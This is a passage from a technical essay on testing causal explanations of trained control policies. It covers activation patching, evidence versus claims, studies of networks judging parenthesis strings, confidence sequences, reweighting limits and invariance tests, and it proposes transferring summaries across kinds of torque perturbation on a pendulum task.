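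Whether such a reaction spoils the explanation depends on the question, much as Grant and colleagues say of patching. The policy's behaviour in unfamiliar states matters to an engineer who wants to know what happens when a valve sticks, but it is a distraction when the question is why the policy usually succeeds, and it could dominate the fit if the shifts are strong. Grant and colleagues' remedy has no direct equivalent here, because pulling a rod back towards its usual path would mean pushing it again. Discarding the episodes that strayed furthest would not work either, because it would select episodes by an effect of the pushes. The practical choice is to limit the pushes, as Kekić and colleagues did.

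Realistic interventions are also harder to limit to one variable. An image editor can change one object and leave the rest of the screen alone, but changing an early torque changes everything that follows in the episode. Atrey and colleagues call interventions "fat-hand" when they unintentionally alter other relevant parts of a system. A torque shift can show the effect of torque, but it is poorly suited to isolating the effect of velocity or angle because it can change both.

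### Does an explanation have to be causal?

Joshi and colleagues see such failures as a mismatch between evidence and claims. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has claims about associations at the bottom, claims about interventions in the middle, and counterfactuals at the top. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the kinds above it.

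Activation patching shows that changing a component is enough to change the output on average. Researchers may then call the component "the" mechanism, which suggests that the network needs it and has no alternative. If the network had a backup route, neither would be true, but the experiment would give the same result. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much a reader takes a verb such as "encodes" to imply.

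They want researchers to state the exact quantity an experiment estimates, the interventions it uses, and the alternatives it cannot distinguish. For a pendulum summary, the quantity would be the average change in return, and the interventions would be independent Gaussian shifts of the torque during the first 75 steps. The alternatives would include summaries that attribute the effect to the velocity instead of the torque. Presenting a heat map with that caption would be a much weaker claim than presenting it as an account of how the policy works.

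Simulators make it unusually easy to answer questions about a policy's individual episodes. To find out whether an episode would have succeeded without the push at step 20, an experimenter can rerun it from the same start with the same random numbers and leave out the push. The answer applies only to that episode, but it does not depend on a fitted model.

Some researchers judge interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. This seems right. In the Atari benchmark, for example, maps made with black squares did very well on the test that used black pixels.

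Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a pattern inside a network can be informative even if it does not cause the behaviour. They trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or by just counting the parentheses of each type. Strings such as "())(" reveal which rule it learned, because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

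The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that determine which positions in a string a network draws information from, while the networks processed ordinary strings. In some networks, a head reliably separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the revealing strings. But about a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

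A network's depth, width and regularisation were sometimes better than its heads at predicting whether it followed the nesting rule. Li and colleagues scored predictors by how often they ranked a network that followed the rule above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For networks trained with familiar settings, predictions from depth, width and regularisation scored 0.95 and predictions from the heads scored 0.85. For a combination of settings that the predictor had not seen, the scores were 0.54 and 0.73.

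Li and colleagues then forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position. Networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected, but networks with another type followed it *more* closely, so heads that had seemed a sign of the rule appeared to work against it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result, as did disturbing the heads one at a time. Researchers rarely check their own findings about a network's internals with several perturbations, but Li and colleagues did, and the finding held.

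This finding, however, holds only for heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on the revealing strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, which the predictions were based on, disturbing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a similar pattern predicted which grammatical rule a network would follow, but disturbing it had almost no effect. Li and colleagues accept that the reversal in the parentheses task shows only that such cases exist.

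They also found that equalising the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the revealing strings. The networks could apparently compensate for the loss in familiar conditions but not elsewhere. This result is more worrying for anyone who relies on interventions, because someone who ran the causal test only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Small perturbations can likewise miss a weakness in a policy that corrects them well.

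Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a conclusion more favourable to causal methods. They predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct in tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to causes. This is compatible with the result of Li and colleagues, who compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned. A side effect of learning a rule can be used to identify the networks that learned it, even if it doesn't help predict whether a particular answer is correct.

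Neither study perturbed actions, so both are only distantly related to causal summaries of policies. Li and colleagues' approach would still be easy to try. Training 270 pendulum policies would take about 225 hours of computing, and researchers could then look for patterns in undisturbed episodes that predict which policies fail under a steady push. Such a pattern might work well for choosing between policies, but it would be a poor guide to repairing one. In the parentheses task, strengthening every head associated with the nesting rule would have made some networks worse at following it.

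## How to test an explanation on perturbations it was not learned from

None of the case studies fits a summary to each of several kinds of perturbation and tests it on the other kinds. No published study appears to have done this, so the programme described here is a proposal, and its figures for the pendulum and the toy system are calculations, not experimental results. Several parts of the programme come from causal statistics and neural network research, where researchers have already tried them.

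### Stating the claim as an average

The claim that more negative torque would help Policy B doesn't say which starting positions it covers or what else is disturbing the motor. A testable version names both:

θ = E_s∼D, i∼Π [ Y(s, i) ]

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that researchers write every interventional test of a neural network in terms of a distribution D of starting states, a distribution Π of pushes, and a score Y from one episode, such as the return or the error in a predicted return. It proposes that they then put guaranteed error bounds around the estimate.

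The simplest bound applies to scores between 0 and 1. If the experimenter fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average score lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of θ. In practice people look at the results after 100 tests, look again after 500, and stop when they like what they see, which invalidates the bound. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain θ at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The simple version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test. These amounts add up to δ, so the experimenter can check after every test and stop at any time.

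Bounds like these use only the range of the score, so they are loose for the pendulum, whose return over the counted steps can be anywhere from about −2,034 to 0. Even with 100,000 batches and n fixed in advance, the 95% bound is ±8.7 reward units, more than three times the gap between Policy A's better and worse starting sides. A tighter bound comes from imagining a gambler who bets against a candidate value of θ. If the candidate is correct, the gambler's money is unlikely ever to reach 1/δ times the starting stake, so the experimenter can reject the candidate if it does. This bound adapts to how much the scores vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

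An experimenter may also want to concentrate on pushes that seem to cause failures. To keep θ unchanged, Asiaee draws a fraction 1 − α of the interventions from Π and the rest from any other distribution, then weights each result by how much more or less likely that intervention is under Π than under the mixture. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In a comparison over five random seeds, ordinary sampling needed the fewest tests at the median, both to expose a poor explanation (88, against 118 and 201 for two adaptive schemes) and to certify a good one (1,217, against 3,800 and 1,708). I expect adaptive sampling to help little on the pendulum at first.

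Naming Π matters. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by cutting one of its layers from 512 units to 256. Asiaee then replaced some of that layer's values with those from a run on another image, did the same in the simplified network, and checked whether both networks still predicted the same digit. Each value had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being replaced.

| How the layer was simplified | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
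|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using fitted maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

An author who reported only the left column could call any of these simplifications faithful. In a separate comparison, the measures of agreement were indistinguishable at swap rates up to 20%, but at 50% one gave 0.674 and another 0.578. The results for the language model GPT-2 Small compare groups of components, not kinds of intervention, so they don't show whether it is equally sensitive to the kind of intervention.

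Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of distributions, and states that the method certifies an estimate, not the explanation. The interval around a summary's average score can be very narrow even when the summary is wrong about the causes.

### One summary for each kind of push

For the pendulum, a reasonable family of perturbations would change one property of the original pushes at a time. The sizes below are based on the earlier estimate of about 1.5 for the standard deviation.

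| Kind of push | Change from the original | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Half size | Standard deviation 0.75 | Weak signal |
| Double size | Standard deviation 3 | Half the shifts exceed the motor's limit even from zero torque |
| Uniform | Same standard deviation, nothing beyond 2.6 | No data for the outer part of the omega map |
| Correlated | Correlation of 0.9 between successive shifts | Few rapid reversals |
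| Single step | One shift at a random step | No information about pairs of shifts |
| Constant | One shift, repeated for 75 steps | Cannot separate one step from another |
| Replacement | Random torque instead of the policy's own | The size of the shift depends on the state |

Constant pushes are a good test for omega maps learned from other pushes. They would be useless for learning a map, because every step receives the same shift and only the total effect is visible. Replacement has to be handled differently, because the omega map takes shifts as its input and the shift is unknown until the policy has chosen the torque it would have used. The experimenter could record that torque and calculate the shift afterwards, or test only whether Z still predicts the return.

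For a summary fitted to pushes of kind a and tested on kind b, a natural score is

S(a→b) = 1 − E_i∼b [ (Ȳ(i) − Ŷ_a(i))² ] / Var_i∼b [ Ȳ(i) ]

Here Ȳ(i) is the average return of the test episodes with shifts i, and Ŷ_a(i) is the summary's prediction from the shifts alone. The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average return under b, and negative for anything worse. Episodes with the same shifts must all go into either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise, the summary could score well by memorising their returns.

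The earlier example with a single shift d and a return of d − d³ shows how to read the scores. The summaries are straight lines, and all three distributions have a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Fitted to | Tested on Gaussian | Tested on uniform | Tested on two-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.13 | −2.05 | −2.69 |
| Uniform | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Two-point | −0.45 | −0.86 | 1.00 |

The line fitted to uniform shifts scores better on two-point shifts than on uniform ones. Comparing scores along a row would therefore misleadingly suggest that the line transfers well, even though a line fitted to two-point shifts would have scored 1. The fair comparison is down a column, between a summary fitted to another kind of push and one fitted to the kind being tested. With eight kinds of push, including the original, there are 56 such comparisons, and about three would look significant at the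 5% level by chance. Dividing δ by 56 is a crude but safe correction.

#### Comparing the maps themselves

Two summaries can make similar predictions from different maps, so the maps should also be compared directly. Because Z has no fixed scale, a natural choice is the measure Kekić and colleagues used in their synthetic tests, essentially √(1 − r²), where r is here the correlation between the two learned versions of Z for the same episodes. The episodes should include equal numbers from each kind of push, because two maps that differ only under constant pushes would look identical on jittery episodes. The same calculation on a shared set of shifts compares the omega maps.

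Maps can differ by chance, so a difference between them is hard to interpret without knowing how large chance differences usually are. Measuring this requires several refits for each kind of perturbation, each with a new random seed and newly drawn perturbations. If maps from two Gaussian samples correlate at 0.82 and maps from Gaussian and uniform samples at 0.80, the difference between the maps probably doesn't come from the shape of the distribution. Changing only the seeds is not enough, because every refit would then share the chance features of one sample.

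### How far the existing data can stretch

An obvious way to save computing is to reuse the original episodes and give more weight to those whose shifts would be common under the new distribution. If q is the density of the old shifts and p that of the new ones, each vector gets the weight w = p/q. The standard measure of what survives is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted vectors that would be about as informative:

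n_eff = N / E_q[w²]

Suppose the new shifts are also independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation s times the old one. For a single step,

E_q[w²] = ∫ p²/q = 1 / ( s√(2 − s²) )

This holds for s below √2, and beyond that the average is infinite. The steps are independent, so over 75 steps the factor is raised to the 75th power.

| New size relative to old | Factor for one step | Factor for 75 steps | Effective vectors out of 100,000 |
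|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.512 | 3 × 10¹³ | Practically none |
| 0.8 | 1.072 | 182 | 550 |
| 0.9 | 1.019 | 4.0 | 25,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.023 | 5.4 | 18,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.114 | 3,200 | 31 |
| 1.3 | 1.382 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | Practically none |

So we can use the old data to answer questions about shifts 10% larger, but not shifts 30% larger or half the size. Small shifts are common in the data, but a half-size vector needs nearly all 75 of its shifts to be small at once, which practically never happens. The same limit applies to correlated shifts. By a similar calculation, a correlation of 0.2 between successive shifts leaves about 3,600 effective vectors. The average squared weight becomes infinite at a correlation somewhere just above a third, so we can't use the old data to study a correlation as high as 0.9.

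Asiaee's bound on the weights does not avoid this, because it applies only when a known share of the sample comes from the new distribution. Every row of the proposed family requires new episodes.

Reweighting still works for short stretches of steps. If the shifts grow by 30% at only five chosen steps, the effective number of vectors falls by a factor of 1.382⁵, or about 5, which leaves some 20,000. Anyone with the original data could therefore check whether the omega map for steps 60 to 64 changes when the shifts there get larger.

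### A formal test of invariance

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses invariance to test which variables cause an outcome Y. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself. An environment can be an experiment, a place or a period. For every possible set of candidate causes, the procedure checks whether one regression equation with one distribution of errors fits all the environments. It keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. If the statistical test has an error rate of at most α, all the variables it keeps are true causes with probability at least 1 − α.

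With a single environment the procedure returns the empty set, because invariance can't be tested without a second environment to compare. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the data identify. Each vector of shifts in the pendulum data could count as an environment, but all 100,000 vectors come from the same narrow family.

For causal summaries, each kind of push would be an environment and Z the only candidate cause. Peters and colleagues describe a quick version that fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, have the same mean and variance in every environment. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) did the same with flexible curves and found the approach fairly robust across many simulations. They warn that no useful test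 of this kind has a guaranteed error rate for arbitrary nonlinear relations, and that the approach often misses causes when there are more than two.

The search over sets would be infeasible for the roughly 225 values recorded in the disturbed part of an episode, because they form about 5 × 10⁶⁷ subsets. But it is worth testing one small set, the rod's angle and velocity when the pushes stop. As noted earlier, the later return depends on little else, so this pair should pass for every kind of push. If it fails, either the fitted curve or the test is faulty, and we could learn nothing from a failure by Z.

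The same pair shows the limit of the approach. The explanation "the return depends on where the rod is when the pushes stop" is perfectly invariant but explains almost nothing about the policy. Invariance tests favor explanations that name the last cause before the outcome, but an engineer usually wants to know about earlier causes.

The pushes have to end before the counted steps begin, because the reward includes a penalty for torque and a later push would change the return directly. The size of any difference matters more than its statistical significance, since with ten million independent episodes a gap of about a thousandth of a standard deviation would be significant. When several sets of variables pass, the result can still be informative. If {torque, angle} and {velocity, angle} both pass and no other sets do, Heinze-Deml and colleagues would conclude that angle is a cause and that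 at least one of torque and velocity is too. Reporting that conclusion is more honest than showing a heat map that happens to credit torque over velocity.

### Acting on the explanation

Policy B's omega map, which recommends more negative torque, implies a number as well as a direction. If i_c is a shift of −c at the chosen steps, the predicted gain in average return is

G(c) = α [ ω(i_c) − ω(0) ]

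The experimenter would write down G for several strengths, say 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, then run the policy with each one. Every corrected episode should be paired with an uncorrected one that has the same start and random numbers, so that most of the random variation cancels out of the difference. Asiaee recommends this pairing when comparing two explanations.

The direction alone is a weak test. Anyone who has watched the rod fall in the positive direction would guess that a negative push helps, and linear TCR says so too. The size and timing of the gain are harder to guess. Three comparisons would make the test more demanding:

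- the same correction with the opposite sign, which should lower the return by the amount the map predicts
- the same correction at steps where the map shows little effect
- the prediction from linear TCR, which nTCR ought to beat if its extra complexity is worth having

Each correction should be tested with and without the original jitter, because a constant offset can help a steady motor but harm a jittery one, as the curve d − d³ showed. The omega map does not cover corrections that act only near the top or continue past step 75. Such a correction may be the repair an engineer wants, but its failure would not be evidence against the map.

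A correction that has no effect is hard to interpret. In the parentheses experiments of Li and colleagues, disabling a network's attention patterns had effects on ordinary strings that correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that a null result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, since a backup mechanism may have taken over. For the pendulum, the gain should therefore be reported separately for different starting positions, including ones from which the policy rarely recovers.

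### Planting a defect

When researchers deliberately build a fault into a policy, they know at least part of the correct explanation in advance, which they don't with an ordinary trained policy. A few of Li and colleagues' networks had a similar fault, though nobody had planted it. These networks used only the first symbol of unfamiliar strings, a shortcut they did not use on ordinary strings.

In the toy system, a healthy policy corrects half of the position error at each step. One faulty version corrects by at most 1 per step, and another reacts one step late. The table gives each policy's typical error under independent pushes with a standard deviation of 1.2, and its error after 75 steps of a steady push of 1.2.

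| Policy | Independent pushes | Steady push |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Correction never exceeds 1 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Correction comes one step late | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Jitter barely reveals the limited correction, and a steady push doesn't reveal the delay at all. An experimenter who used only one kind of push would find little or nothing wrong with one of these faulty policies.

On the pendulum, the simplest way to plant a fault is to alter the torque after the policy has chosen it, for example by halving it whenever the rod swings counterclockwise. The rule is then known exactly. It is also worth training a policy on a damaged motor and testing it on a sound one. This fault is more natural, but the policy may adapt in unintended ways, which makes the correct explanation uncertain. A reader who doesn't know which policies are faulty should see heat maps of both faulty and healthy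 ones in random order and say what, if anything, is wrong with each, so that false alarms are counted too.

The hit rate applies only to faults that someone thought to plant. A method that finds nine out of ten planted faults might still miss most of the faults that training produces by itself.

### Controls

Shuffling the shifts between batches is the easiest control to run and needs no new episodes. The experimenter keeps each batch of 100 episodes together but assigns it the shifts from another batch, then fits the summary as usual. The omega map should be flat and its predictions should score about zero. If not, the fitting procedure is finding patterns in noise. Twenty shuffles are enough for a rough test. If the effect is real, the unshuffled data should score higher than all 20, which would happen by chance only about one time in 21.

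Shuffling the batch labels would probably not flatten the tau map, because rods that start on the right still earn more under Policy A whatever label their batch carries. Any pattern that remains reflects ordinary correlation within episodes and should not be attributed to the pushes.

Comparing summaries across policies for the same task provides a different check. Gravity and the reward formula are the same for every pendulum policy, and a summary might describe little else. The experimenter would fit summaries to perhaps ten policies, using the same pushes for all. Some of the policies would be only partly trained, because well-trained policies may behave alike and therefore have similar summaries. If the summaries differ no more between policies than between refits for one policy, they describe the task rather than the policy. Huber and colleagues found a milder version of this problem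 in Atari games, where scrambling a network's last layer left some saliency maps almost unchanged.

The test also needs a positive control, which the synthetic systems provide. Their correct summary doesn't depend on the kind of perturbation, so their transfer scores should be close to the ceiling. If they aren't, poor transfer on the pendulum could come from the fitting procedure.

### Reading the results

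| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Good transfer, and maps that agree across pushes but differ between policies | The summary describes the policy over the tested range |
| Good transfer to other sizes, poor transfer to correlated or constant pushes | The summary is local to brief, independent pushes |
| Good transfer from maps that disagree | The data do not settle which variables deserve the credit |
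| Poor transfer from maps that agree | The maps share a limitation, such as having no terms for pairs of shifts |
| Refits on the same pushes disagree as much as fits to different pushes | Too few data, or an artefact of the fit |
| Much the same map for every policy | The summary describes the task |

Based on the earlier calculations, transfer to correlated and constant pushes will most likely be poor for the pendulum. Real results will probably be messier than the table. For example, the map for Policy A might transfer while the map for Policy B does not.

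### Why the list of tests never ends

Even if every push had the same size and could point in only one of two directions, there would be about 4 × 10²² different sequences over 75 steps. A policy could respond normally to every sequence tested and still fail on an untested one. This point is simpler than the conjecture of Kekić and colleagues about perturbations that never occur, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about noise.

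For the pendulum, this problem has a partial solution. A policy without memory reacts only to the current angle and velocity, so a researcher can plot its average torque over a fine grid of both and see the whole rule. A region where the policy pushes the wrong way would show up even if no episode had visited it. The table-tennis policy observes 22 numbers (four joint angles, four joint velocities, eight pressures, and the position and velocity of the ball), and ten values of each would make 10²² combinations, too many to test. An experimenter can only choose pushes that resemble the disturbances expected in use, add a few that don't, and report which pushes were used.

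Li and colleagues point out that well-understood instruments come with engineering tolerances, which specify the conditions under which the instruments may fail. The tolerance for a pendulum summary might specify that the summary predicts the return for independent torque shifts with standard deviations from 0.75 to 3 during the first 75 steps, fails for constant shifts above 0.5, and has not been tested with a delayed motor.
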